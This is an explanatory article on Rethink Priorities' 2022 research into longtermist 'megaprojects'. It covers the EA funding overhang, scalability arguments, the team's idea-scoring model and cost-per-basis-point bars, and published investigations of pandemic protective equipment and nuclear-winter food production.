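# Rethink Priorities' research on longtermist megaprojects

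## Why did Rethink Priorities look for projects that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars?

Rethink Priorities is a non-profit research organisation in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. At the start of 2022 it formed a General Longtermism team. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists think the most pressing part of that work is reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe.

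The team's main job was to help start "megaprojects", meaning projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Charity researchers normally ask how much good each dollar does rather than look for ways to spend more. In its early years, the EA movement focused almost entirely on the good done per dollar, but by 2021 its finances had changed enough that some members began to ask how much money a project could use.

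### The funding overhang

In July 2021 Ben Todd, who ran the EA career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to the movement's causes (80,000 Hours, *Is effective altruism growing?*, 2021). He thought the "funding overhang", the money beyond what existing projects could use well, was larger in absolute terms than in 2015. He attributed this to high returns on donors' assets and the creation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

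Todd warned in a talk that October, published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, a range of about $9 billion to $230 billion. He estimated that committed funds had grown 37% a year since 2015. Much of that growth came from one donor, Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose Facebook shares had risen and whose newer company, Asana, had gone public. Bankman-Fried held the other large fortune, which Forbes valued at $24 billion in mid-2022, a few months before FTX collapsed. The overhang could therefore shrink as fast as it had grown, because it depended on the value of shares and cryptocurrency held by a very small number of people.

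People seeking grants also had trouble seeing the overhang. In an August 2021 discussion on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one participant said founders acted as if money were scarce because they still found it hard to get. Another asked why, if there was so much funding, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to community-building projects, had only about $65,000 available. The fund's chair answered that the figure was too low and later put it at $444,000. Neither figure is much evidence for or against the overhang, which was a claim about donors' total wealth, because a single fund's balance can be low in a rich movement. Another reply came closer to explaining the overhang in longtermist funding. The commenter wrote that it is hard to think of a project whose long-run effects are clearly good, and harder still to carry one out.

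### Todd's call for larger projects

On 5 August 2021, Todd (2021) argued in a Twitter thread, *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, that the movement now needed some projects that could use $100 million. He wrote that most EA projects aimed to use up to about $10 million a year.

On this view, the bottleneck was people who could build such projects. Two days later, the forum post *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (Kirsten, 2021) quoted Todd as especially keen to find founders for projects of $100 million a year or more. He allowed that this might first take a bigger pipeline of smaller projects. He also found it striking that the movement's largest organisations from before 2015 were still among its largest.

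Kirsten, who posts under a first name only, was not surprised, because most EA charities do office work, which costs relatively little. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spent about $6 million in 2020, excluding the money it passed on to others. The Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million that year because it delivers bednets. A charity that spends half its budget on staff, at $200,000 per person, needs 250 employees to spend $100 million. Kirsten argued that to spend on that scale, the movement would have to found organisations that make or deliver something physical, such as vaccines or systems for detecting new diseases, and find managers who could negotiate contracts and run supply chains.

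Commenters replied with examples of large desk-based organisations. Nineteen American universities each spend over $1 billion a year on research, and the research institute RTI has a budget of nearly $1 billion. Kirsten accepted RTI as a good counterexample. But EA organisations often want staff with a detailed understanding of EA thinking, which few people have, whereas a university does not need its staff to share a particular outlook. This makes it hard for EA organisations to grow quickly, even if they could become large eventually, and Todd had called for projects for the near future.

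Todd clarified in the same discussion that founders should aim for something like cost-effectiveness multiplied by scale. Research and advocacy can often be ten times as cost-effective as large physical projects, so a research group that spends $10 million might do as much good as a physical project that spends $100 million. He complained that EA founders thought too much like small donors, who take a project's size as given and consider only the return on the next dollar.

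The mood continued into May 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* that EA's finances were very different from when it started, and that this was an enormous responsibility.

### The General Longtermism team

Linch Zhang, who had worked at Rethink Priorities since October 2020, led the new team from January 2022. Researcher Renan Araujo, senior researcher Ben Snodin and research fellow Max Räuker joined in February, though Räuker left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Buhl joined as a research assistant in August, followed in September by three more fellows, Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien. The team averaged about five full-time staff over the year. It spent roughly $721,000 in its first eleven months, well under a hundredth of what one of its megaprojects would have spent in a year.

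Rethink Priorities said its primary aim for the project was to do research and other work that would lead to "faster and better creation" of longtermist megaprojects. Its secondary aim was to work out which "intermediate goals" people who want to improve the long-term future should pursue. An intermediate goal is a state of the world that is easier to aim at than a good future itself.

The team planned to imagine a megaproject or other goal that the world might reach in five to twenty years, then ask what someone could do now to bring it about, whether that was recommending a grant, doing more research, or starting a small organisation with room to grow. They planned to put most of their effort into a "project-first" approach. They would pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder existed, narrow these to between five and ten by studying feasibility, and only then look for a founder.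 They also intended to find able founders first and match them to projects, and to offer operational support to existing organisations. In practice, the team moved towards smaller projects even before the money shrank.

### Size as a means

The team had not explained in public why anyone should want a project because it is expensive. The researcher Michael Aird offered an argument on 24 January 2022 in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* (Aird, 2022). He credited conversations with Zhang but marked the post as his personal view. He started from the worry that the idea confuses cost with achievement. People define a megaproject by its inputs, which nobody values for their own sake, and if a small project can have the same effect as a large one, the small one is better. His examples were 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,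 which all cost far less than a megaproject but, in his view, probably had enough impact to have justified spending at that level.

Efficiency, however, is only a proxy for doing the most good. A funder who always takes the option with the highest return per dollar may pass over a less efficient one with a much larger total effect. Size is also a proxy, and Aird gave three reasons why it deserved more attention than the movement had given it. First, many of the things worth doing on a large scale are expensive. Second, EA groups had tended not to think of such projects, or not to attempt them, because they were used to being thrifty and perhaps lacked ambition, so there were probably good ideas that nobody had used. Third, choosing and running big projects takes particular skills, which people learn by doing it and can use again.

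Aird wrote the post in about an hour and a half and was only moderately confident that its message was useful. The point about skill also depends on funding, because practice in running large organisations is worth having if somebody will pay for more of them later.

### Alpha, Beta and the baseline

Peter Wildeford made the most precise version of the case in a comment on Aird's post. The Inside View's *Peter Wildeford on Forecasting* introduces him as co-CEO of Rethink Priorities. On 3 March, he expanded the comment into a post, *In current EA, scalability matters* (Wildeford, 2022), noting that it gave only his own opinion and that nobody else at Rethink Priorities had seen it beforehand.

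Wildeford imagined a world with a handful of projects. Alpha, Beta and Gamma each have a fixed price and can be bought only once. GiveDeltaly, a play on the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, takes any amount of money and produces one unit of impact for every $2,000. It is the baseline, where money goes when there is nothing better to fund.

| Project | Cost | Units of impact | Cost per unit | Units the same money buys at the baseline | Gain over the baseline |
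|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 | 50 | 950 |
| Beta | $100 million | 200,000 | $500 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Gamma | $1 billion | 300,000 | $3,333 | 500,000 | −200,000 |

A donor with a small budget would prefer Alpha, which is five times as cost-effective as Beta. If the donor instead had $2 billion and could pay $200,000 for research that finds a second project identical to either Alpha or Beta, which one should the research look for?

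Either way, the donor funds the original Alpha and Beta. If the research finds another Beta, $1,799.7 million is left for GiveDeltaly, which yields 899,850 units, for a total of 1,300,850. If it finds another Alpha, $1,899.6 million is left for GiveDeltaly, which yields 949,800 units, for a total of 1,151,800. Finding another Beta is therefore worth 149,050 more units, even though Beta is less cost-effective than Alpha. Wildeford gives 1,350,350 for the plan with two Betas, but this arithmetic error doesn't change the conclusion.

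The table's last column shows why. A project's value to a rich donor is its impact minus what the same money would have achieved at the baseline. Equivalently, it is the project's cost-effectiveness minus the baseline's, multiplied by the amount the project can absorb. Size therefore adds value only when a project is more cost-effective than the baseline. A participant in the discussion of Kirsten's post wrote much the same formula in August 2021, and a commenter called SjirH raised it with Wildeford in March. Alpha beats the baseline by a wide margin but can absorb very little money. Beta has a narrower margin but can absorb a thousand times as much. Gamma is the biggest project, but funding it makes the portfolio worse because a billion dollars would do more good in GiveDeltaly.

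SjirH did not think this showed that scalability had become more important, since the formula was as true in 2010 as in 2022. But the bar for funding falls as money becomes plentiful, so large projects of middling efficiency now clear it. In the example, if donors could place unlimited money at $400 a unit instead of $2,000, Beta would produce 50,000 fewer units than the same money spent at that price, and nobody should look for another project like it.

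SjirH also asks why the donor can do the research only once, which is a stronger objection. At the example's prices, an Alpha and the search for it together cost $300,000, or $300 a unit, while a Beta and its search cost about $501 a unit. A donor who could repeat the search without limit should therefore spend all the money on Alphas, which would yield about 6.7 million units from $2 billion, compared with about 3.8 million from Betas. A donor might also save the money and wait for something better, an option that Wildeford mentioned in a footnote but set aside for simplicity.

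But spending $2 billion on Alphas means finding more than 6,600 of them, and somebody has to think of each one, check it and find a person to run it. A commenter called Ardenlk wrote on Wildeford's post that a project that cannot grow creates hidden work, since its backers must find a new one as soon as it can't use more money. SjirH granted that the example would hold if research capacity were very tight, and that this might be the case. So the argument for megaprojects depends on both plentiful money and a shortage of people who can find and start good projects, which is roughly what Todd had described.

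Longtermists also lacked the fairly clear baseline that global health has. Cash transfers can absorb billions, and Wildeford noted that GiveWell was looking for opportunities at least eight times as good as those. One participant in the discussion of Kirsten's post observed that longtermism had no equivalent, so founders could not tell how good a scalable project had to be to be worth starting. Another suggested using the value of Open Philanthropy's last longtermist dollar, which is extremely uncertain, or carbon offsetting, which could absorb huge sums but seemed more like a lower bound than a standard to aim at. Without a baseline figure, nobody can fill in the last column of the table, and a longtermist Gamma is hard to tell from a longtermist Beta.

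### Skilled people as the scarce resource

If people are the scarce resource, the case for large projects needs to be made carefully, because those projects use people as well as money. One reader of Aird's post thought the question was simpler than Aird had made it. The reader argued that impact equals cost-effectiveness times cost, so doubling either has the same effect.

The reply, apparently from Aird, was that doubling each employee's impact is better than doubling the number of employees. He imagined one button that would make 80,000 Hours twice as large with the same impact per employee, and another that would keep its size and double each employee's impact. The second would be better because it would leave the extra people free to do something else. The reader answered that such buttons do not exist, that making a project more efficient also takes work, and that with so much money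 left over it made sense to fund less efficient projects. Aird agreed about money but said that trained staff whom employers had already vetted were still scarce. He knew several who could move to any of a number of valuable jobs but could hold only one at a time.

The baseline formula shows how both could have a point. Doubling Beta's size raises its gain over the baseline from 150,000 to 300,000 units, while doubling its cost-effectiveness raises the gain to 350,000. The difference of 50,000 is what the additional $100 million would have bought from GiveDeltaly. This difference shrinks towards zero as money becomes more plentiful, because the next-best use of money gets worse, but it stays large for skilled people, whose next-best use is still very good. A megaproject that spends its money on equipment or construction therefore fits the conditions of 2021 much better than one that would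 hire several hundred of the movement's ablest researchers.

### The trouble with the word

Outside effective altruism, "megaproject" already referred to undertakings such as dams, railways and bridges that typically cost $1 billion or more. The Project Management Institute's *Megaprojects* reports an estimate that nine in ten of them overrun their budgets, frequently by more than 50% in real terms, and often bring smaller benefits than promised. Some forum members wondered whether to read the label as a recommendation or a warning.

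The usual answer was that EA writers didn't mean large construction projects when they said "megaprojects". The EA Forum's *Megaprojects* page defines the term as a project that could deploy $100 million or more a year, and doesn't mention construction. (The General Longtermism team set a somewhat higher threshold of "hundreds of millions".) The two kinds of project are closer in size than they look, though. As one commenter pointed out, $100 million a year for an indefinite period has a present value of about $1.25 billion at a discount rate of 8%. Large software projects and government programmes have also failed in ways similar to construction projects, and critics thought this was because they involved many parties and couldn't be developed incrementally.

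That last condition matters more than the total. Funders can stop at each stage of a project that starts small and grows as it succeeds, but not once they have committed $100 million at the outset to a plan that is hard to change. GiveDirectly and most successful technology companies grew to their present scale gradually. Participants in the forum discussion accordingly defined a megaproject as any project that might eventually grow to $100 million a year, including very small efforts that would first have to succeed several times over. A commenter on Wildeford's post, omernevo, added that a project need not be scalable, or even cost-effective, early on, as long as its founders have a reasonable path to making it so.

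The General Longtermism team had planned along these lines, since it hoped to incubate organisations that could later become megaprojects. Some of the ideas being discussed fitted the plan badly. One person in the forum discussion had proposed underground shelters, each holding more than a hundred people and keeping them supplied for over thirty years. That person conceded that the warnings about construction applied. Much of the cost would go on digging and building something new and difficult, and most of that money would have to be spent before the shelter could protect anyone.

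## How did the team collect ideas and decide which were promising?

When the team was starting in the spring of 2022, people in the movement had already posted several long lists of possible megaprojects, so collecting ideas was fairly easy. Choosing between them was harder, and most of what the team built was meant to help with that.

### The public lists

Nathan Young started an early discussion on the EA Forum in 2021 by asking for projects that could use $100 million. The most upvoted answer was to replace the money the MacArthur Foundation was withdrawing from nuclear policy. Others suggested taking over private prisons in the United States, or hiring ten world-class security experts to protect organisations that hold dangerous technical knowledge.

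*EA megaprojects continued*, by Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues, added seventeen more ideas. These included an EA university, a large scholarship foundation, and a coal mine left untouched so that survivors of a catastrophe would have fuel to restart industry. The contributors, including Räuker, who later joined the team, did not expect every idea to be better than a donation to GiveDirectly.

Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* covers only biosecurity. They proposed an early detection centre that would test samples from travellers for any dangerous pathogen, known or unknown, and cost less than $50 million a year. They also proposed "super PPE", protective equipment that would work in an extreme pandemic and be cheap enough for a government to stockpile, and refuges costing very roughly $100 million to $300 million each. They thought most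 of their projects could cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by about 1% in relative terms. If that risk is 1% over the next century, each of those projects could reduce it by about 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point.

The FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker that Bankman-Fried's foundation launched in early 2022, kept its own list of project ideas. The fund was particularly keen on projects its staff thought could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In a competition that closed on 7 March, it offered $5,000 for each new idea it added to the list (FTX Future Fund, 2022). For example, entrants suggested offering EA-related books to 10,000 libraries and opening shared EA offices in up to 100 towns and cities. The fund received close to 1,000 submissions, according to *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022).

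Forum votes were little help in sorting the ideas. Three of the competition's six winners had posted their entries publicly, and a commenter found that none of those entries was among the 75 most upvoted. On the list by Grimm and colleagues, another commenter discounted the votes for the nuclear policy idea because they thought most voters lacked good models of existential risk.

The team has said only that it used existing lists, talked to experts and sometimes came up with ideas itself. Its later investigations are a little more specific. Buhl credited the PPE idea to Snyder-Beattie and Alley. The investigation of AI alignment prizes quotes examples from the Future Fund's list, though the idea for prizes may have come from elsewhere. The team very probably knew the list that Räuker had worked on, but nothing it published traces an idea to that list or to Young's thread.

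### From a few hundred ideas to about a hundred

Zhang led the first work on a method for choosing between ideas. Räuker and Araujo took over, and Buhl and Araujo finished it. Zhang's account for Rethink Priorities admits that the project was hard to do well and that the real process was "iterative and messy". Tidied up, it went like this:

1. The team gathered a few hundred ideas.
2. It removed duplicates, along with ideas that were vague, incoherent, clearly low in impact or not very scalable. Slightly more than 100 remained.
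3. It chose five factors and gave each a weight.
4. Buhl and Araujo, with some help from colleagues, quickly scored the ideas.
5. The team looked further into ideas that scored high, that different scorers rated very differently, or that seemed interesting for some other reason.

Even removing duplicates takes judgement. The early detection centre was on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list and was also the Future Fund's sample entry. Grimm and colleagues described a related project, a $700 million-a-year network to monitor wastewater at every US port of entry, and suggested a $100 million pilot in one to three coastal states. Anyone combining the lists has to decide whether these are one idea or three, which affects both the cost and the score.

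The scalability filter at the second step also had a drawback, since it would have excluded Wildeford's small but efficient Alpha before anyone scored it. That was reasonable while the team was looking for megaprojects, but less reasonable once it turned to smaller projects, which it did partly because good ones were easier to find.

Picking ideas that divided the scorers makes sense if the aim is to learn something. If one person rates an idea near the top and another rates it near the bottom, at least one of them is wrong, and more research could help show which. Ten more hours of reading will probably not change the decision about an idea that everyone agrees is mediocre.

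### The five factors

The team's scoring table was a weighted factor model, in which scorers rate each idea on several factors and combine the ratings using fixed weights. The factors were impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, the team's comparative advantage, and cost. The team did not publish definitions of these factors, but its investigations give a fair idea of what they meant.

Impact at scale is the good a project would do once it had grown. For emergency food production, for instance, the estimate covered a series of increasingly large pilots instead of a single one. Tractability is how likely the work is to succeed. Buhl counted two points in PPE's favour: experts in designing it already exist, and a team could learn a lot from a year's trial. Downside risk covers the ways a project could make things worse. For example, a rival country might see a huge stockpile of protective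 suits as a sign that someone is preparing a biological attack.

Unlike the other criteria, comparative advantage concerns Rethink Priorities rather than the project. Buhl thought better PPE was about 60% likely to be among the top 20 ideas on the list, but advised the team not to start anything because groups with more biosecurity expertise were already working on it. That advice doesn't apply to a founder with the right background.

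The weights can matter as much as the scores. In the following invented example, scorers rate two projects from 1 to 5, where 5 is always best, so a 5 for cost means the project is cheap.

| Factor | Shelter network | Research fellowship | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact at scale | 5 | 2 | 50% | 30% |
| Tractability | 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Downside risk | 4 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
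| Comparative advantage | 2 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| Cost | 1 | 4 | 10% | 20% |

With the first weights, the shelters score 3.6 and the fellowship 3.1. With the second, the fellowship scores 3.6 and the shelters 2.9, although nobody has changed their ratings of either project. A funder who suddenly has less money would have good reason to move from something like the first column of weights to the second.

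It is therefore a pity that the real weights are not public. In late 2022, Zhang thought the model was nearly good enough to share, though less useful now that money was short, and expected to publish some version in January or February 2023. There is no sign that this happened. Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, which introduced the published investigations in early 2023, still calls the model "internal" and gives no weights or scores. The team published a list of twenty project ideas, *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, later in 2023.

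Zhang had described a looser approach on 7 February 2022, replying to apatel's (2022) forum question *What are some heuristics for longtermist project evaluation?* Some of it resembles the model. For example, among equally cost-effective projects, Zhang much preferred those that could grow beyond $100 million to those that would stop at $100,000 or $1 million. Zhang also considered questions outside the five factors, namely what people would learn from the project, whether the person running it was "viscerally excited", and whether it could fail quickly, before using a tenth of the time or money. Zhang gave explicit cost-effectiveness more weight for large projects than for small ones. These were personal working thoughts, and Zhang added that in practice a single factor sometimes determined the decision.

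### A price for a basis point

A ranking shows which ideas are better than others but not whether any of them is worth funding. Longtermists lacked a baseline for judging that, so the team used something like one, a cost-effectiveness bar. This is the most a funder should pay to lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one basis point. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on emergency food gives the team's rough median bar as $500 million and mentions a stricter one of $100 million. To meet the $500 million bar, a $50 million project must lower the probability by a tenth of a basis point, or one in 100,000. The $100 million bar requires five times that reduction.

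The team did not explain where these numbers came from. They most likely came from a forum question that Zhang asked in November 2021, before the team existed, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021). Zhang's own answer was to fund projects that cost about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and to lean towards funding at $300 million if the grant was urgent. Zhang leaned weakly against funding a project at $1 billion for the time being but thought it deserved research and seed money, and would not fund a project far above $10 billion.

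Zhang based the lowest figure on a project, which Zhang declined to name, that people had rejected and then came to support within a few years without learning much new about it. Zhang inferred a price from that shift, then raised it twice, once because other grantmakers probably expected such projects to reduce risk less and once because more money might arrive. A friend of Zhang's divided all the movement's money by all the remaining risk, then adjusted the result because the next project is usually worse than the average one. With Todd's $46 billion and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century, the division gives about $28 million per basis point before that adjustment.

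Other people's answers were far apart:

- One respondent guessed that losing $2 billion would raise the risk from 10% to 10.13%, which implies $154 million per basis point.
- Another first said $50 million for well-directed money, then imagined taking that sum away from longtermist organisations in exchange for one basis point, and halved the figure.
- A third had a gut estimate of $1 billion, because good projects were hard to scale up.
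- A commenter derived $20 billion from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, though others pointed out that she had offered a deliberately conservative lower bound on what money could do.

Some of this spread arises because some people estimated what a basis point is worth and others what it costs to buy. With a limited budget, only the cost should set the bar. One person valued the lives of the 7 billion people alive at $5,000 each, which makes a basis point worth $3.5 billion without counting future generations. But nobody should pay that much if the same reduction can be bought for $100 million. Respondents also left the period vague. *What does good look like for longtermism*, which later reused the figures, notes that most respondents seem to have meant a reduction over this century.

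In *.01% Fund* (2022), Zhang proposed a fund for projects that could each reduce risk by at least one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion. The team's figure of $500 million is roughly in the middle of that range, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. The fund was a personal proposal, not a Rethink Priorities project. On 21 September, around the time the team was writing its investigations, Zhang added a warning that the range was "relatively off-the-cuff" and that large decisions should not rely on it too heavily, because people would end up copying each other's numbers. By then Zhang suspected that reducing risk cost more than the range implied.

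A reader of that proposal raised a problem with measuring projects in basis points. Suppose a project removes a 1% risk of extinction from a pandemic. If there is no other extinction risk, the project gains 100 basis points. But if AI will independently cause extinction with 99% probability, the same project lowers the total risk only from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of 1 basis point. Two people can therefore agree on everything about a biosecurity project and still disagree about whether it meets the threshold, because one of them is more worried about AI. Zhang thought the point might be important but had no settled answer.

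### Three routes to a new organisation

This scoring was for the project-first route, which assumed that an ideal founder was available. When the team started from founders instead, it planned to compare each pairing of founder and project with those from the project-first route. For the third route, supporting existing organisations, Zhang encouraged Rethink Priorities to set up a Special Projects team. For a fee, that team handles financial oversight and operations for outside projects, while their founders keep control of decisions.

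Assuming an ideal founder makes ideas easier to compare, but it puts off the question of how to find one, which may be the hardest part. Zhang thought that having a great founder who suits the project was one of the most important determinants of success, and Snyder-Beattie and Alley suspected that executive talent was the biggest constraint on the projects they listed. An idea can therefore rank first and never be carried out because nobody suitable is found to lead it.

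### Thirteen speedruns

The team called its first investigations "speedruns". A junior researcher, usually with no expertise in the subject, spent 10 to 15 hours over a few days working out what a project would involve, then made rough estimates of its cost-effectiveness, its risks and how much a new organisation would add to existing efforts. The team wanted an acceptable understanding of many projects rather than a good understanding of a few, and wanted to give its new researchers some practice.

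The team chose topics partly by their scores in the model, but also considered whether a researcher was interested, how much work on the subject already existed, and how soon it needed to make a decision. It had planned at least 20 speedruns but stopped at 13 to reconsider when FTX collapsed.

Rethink Priorities then scheduled only three speedruns for publication. These had not grown into longer projects and were already close to readable at the start of 2023. Rethink Priorities warned that it did not choose them based on how promising they looked, so they are not necessarily the team's favourites.

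A reader of Zhang's annual account had seen a related problem coming. If the team never revealed the topics of unpromising speedruns, the reader wrote, outsiders would see a skewed sample, so it should publish every topic even where it held back the work. Zhang agreed to raise this with the team and expected to share the topics by default. The introduction to the series then included a list with a reason for each decision. Twelve of the thirteen topics were:

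| Topic | Decision |
|---|---|
| Affordable super PPE | Publish |
| AI alignment prizes | Publish |
| Rapidly scaling up food production in a nuclear winter | Publish |
| Quick ranking of all AI projects on the team's list | Too time-consuming to publish |
| AI ethics organisation | Too time-consuming to publish |
| Central hub for AI safety or AI governance | Too time-consuming to publish |
| Manuals for restarting civilisation | Too time-consuming to publish |
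| AI auditing organisation | Not public |
| AI whistleblowing organisation | Not public |
| Support for independent researchers | Became a larger project |
| Coordination for the biosecurity community | Mainly of internal use |
| Programmes for testing and building research skills | Mainly of internal use, and time-consuming |

"Time-consuming" could mean that a write-up was at an unusually early stage, that readers might easily misunderstand it, or that it contained a lot of information that could be dangerous to spread. The list gives the team's reasons for withholding nine speedruns but not what the researchers concluded in them, so an outsider can see that someone spent a couple of days on an AI ethics organisation, but not whether they thought it was a good idea.

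## What did the published investigations find?

Rethink Priorities published three speedruns in February 2023, on protective equipment for pandemics, food production in a nuclear winter, and prizes for AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Marie Buhl wrote the first two and Joe O'Brien the third. They did the work in early autumn 2022 and did not revise the estimates after funding fell.

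### Affordable protective equipment

The first project was to develop the "super PPE" (personal protective equipment) that Snyder-Beattie and Alley had proposed. Buhl's estimate is for a positive pressure suit, which keeps pathogens out by keeping the air pressure higher inside than outside. Existing suits cost about $2,000 and need specialist training. Graham and Milton, two engineers who hoped to develop a better one, noted in *Developing Next Gen PPE to Reduce Biorisks* (2022) that Ebola responders often couldn't work in a heavy protective suit for more than an hour because of the heat.

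Buhl thought such suits would reduce existential risk mainly by keeping essential services running. Governments would stockpile enough for perhaps a tenth of their population for six months. In a very deadly pandemic, medical staff and the people who supply food and electricity could then keep working. If they couldn't, famine, unrest and conflict might follow the disease, and the combination could cause a collapse that the disease alone would not.

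To estimate the cost, Buhl took Graham and Milton's timetable of two to five years and lengthened it to three to ten. Ten senior researchers at $150,000 a year would cost $4.5 million to $15 million, and a hundred prototypes would add $200,000. This seemed too low to her, partly because DARPA, the US military's research agency, had signed a $19.3 million contract for lighter protective gear. She raised the range to between $10 million and $50 million, with a median of $30 million. Milton then sent her his own estimate of $7.4 million to $56.5 million, which he had made using very different inputs.

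The benefit is much harder to estimate. Besides the cost, the model has three inputs: a 50% chance that development succeeds, the existential risk from pandemics this century, and the share of that risk the suit would remove. Buhl based the last two on other people's judgement. For the risk, she used 0.0002% to 3%, the lowest and highest figures in Michael Aird's database. For the share, she used 0.5% to 5%, based on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's estimate of about 1% for most of their projects. She wasn't sure whether they meant existential risk, whether 1% was closer to a minimum or a maximum, or whether they had allowed for the chance that nobody would adopt the equipment.

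The model estimated a median cost of $27 million per basis point, with a 70% confidence interval of $1.8 million to $260 million. The median is far below the roughly $500 million the team was willing to pay. But Buhl gave the model little weight because it added almost nothing to the judgement she had taken from others. She gave the project a 60% chance of being in the team's top 20, also based mainly on the view of Snyder-Beattie and Alley.

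### Who would buy the equipment?

Buhl's model assumes that once the suit exists, governments will stockpile it or manufacturers will be ready to produce it quickly, but it leaves out the cost of either. Aman Patel, who led a group called Technologies for Pandemic Defense, told Buhl he was 80% to 90% confident that the biggest barrier was low demand for highly protective equipment. He thought ordinary companies would develop it if they expected buyers. He was about 70% confident that people in effective altruism should leave the technology to others and work on securing demand, building stockpiles, and testing how well equipment stops the worst pathogens. Buhl found this plausible. A commenter called jvb, who had worked on an early design for a powered respirator, agreed that demand and scale were a major obstacle.

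Later work has mostly taken the direction Patel recommended. In its 2023 list of twenty projects, Rethink Priorities put finding markets for biodefence technology among the five most promising. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends policy advocacy for better equipment. Snyder-Beattie now also favours existing equipment. In *The four pillars* (2025), he calls the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters, the best compromise between protection and price. It costs $20 to $80 and reduces what the wearer inhales by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 or more, compared with 10 to 100 for a disposable N95 mask. A hazmat suit with its own air supply protects far better but costs $2,000 to $10,000.

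The United States has about 50 million essential workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. In 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough to give each worker one a day for about ten days. Reusable respirators for all of them would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, at $20 to $80 each. Stockpiling these respirators is therefore a megaproject, but inventing the suit, at $30 million, is not.

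Including that cost changes the estimate a lot. At the midpoints of Buhl's ranges, pandemic risk is 1.5% and equipment removes 2.75% of it. A stockpile of existing respirators would then reduce existential risk by 4.1 basis points, at a cost of $240 million to $970 million per basis point, so it might or might not meet the team's bar. This assumes that respirators would do as much good as the suits Buhl had in mind.

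No buyer on that scale had appeared by the end of 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked the US government to stockpile enough reusable respirators for essential workers, and asked government and business to give manufacturers a steady signal of demand. It argued for the national stockpile again in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025). Late in 2025 BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, began looking for experienced entrepreneurs to take on the problem. It estimated that stockpiles for North America would cost $1 billion to $20 billion, and suggested that the government, donors or investors in a kind of pandemic insurance might pay.

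Philanthropists have since become more involved. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, opened a new call for biosecurity projects in April 2026 (cwbakerlee, 2026, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*). One of its grantees, ProEquip, is working towards a stockpile for essential workers in the United States.

### Food production in a nuclear winter

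After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and make harvests fail around the world. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) researches foods people could still produce in such conditions. Rethink Priorities looked at whether someone should test these foods in increasingly large pilots. Buhl thought greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves were the best candidates. None would be enough alone. According to ALLFED's research, greenhouses could supply at most about a third of the world's food after a year of expansion.

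A successful pilot might persuade governments to prepare plans, or reveal problems while there was still time to fix them. If a nuclear winter came, the plans would make the famine shorter and less severe, giving countries less reason to fight over food and making collapse less likely. Buhl was unsure how strongly food shortages contribute to existential risk, and was more confident that pandemics do.

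These were her inputs:

- The pilots would cost $10 million to $100 million.
- The chance of a major nuclear war this century was 5% to 26%. The lower figure was Toby Ord's. The higher one extended Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a war between the United States and Russia over 78 years.
- Such a war had about an 11% chance of causing a nuclear winter.
- Together with the risk that a nuclear winter would lead to an existential catastrophe, this gave a total risk from nuclear war of about 0.18% this century.
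- The pilots had a 15% to 60% chance of producing strong food plans, which would then remove 5% to 30% of the risk. Buhl described both ranges as intuition.

The reported result was $260 million per basis point, with an interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That met the team's $500 million bar but not its stricter $100 million bar. Buhl thought somebody should probably do the project, but she gave it only about a 10% chance of being in the top 10 on the team's list.

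### Why ALLFED's estimate was a hundred times better

ALLFED had estimated that its own work was about 100 times as cost-effective as Buhl's figure implied. The most recent ALLFED estimate that Buhl used, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, relied partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. It covers all of ALLFED's work, while Buhl's estimate covers only pilots, but Buhl thought the different inputs explained more of the gap than the difference in scope did.

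ALLFED and Buhl disagree most about what happens after a nuclear war. ALLFED's paper gave a 1% to 90% chance that a full-scale war would lead to an existential catastrophe, and Buhl gave 0.12% to 2%. The geometric midpoints, which suit ranges spread over several orders of magnitude, are about 9.5% and 0.5%, a factor of nearly 20 apart. ALLFED was also roughly two to five times as optimistic about how much of the risk such projects could remove. Together, these differences multiply to a factor of about 40 to 100, which accounts for most of the gap between ALLFED and Buhl. ALLFED also counted the risk from smaller disasters that cut food production by 10%, which Buhl had assumed was too small to matter.

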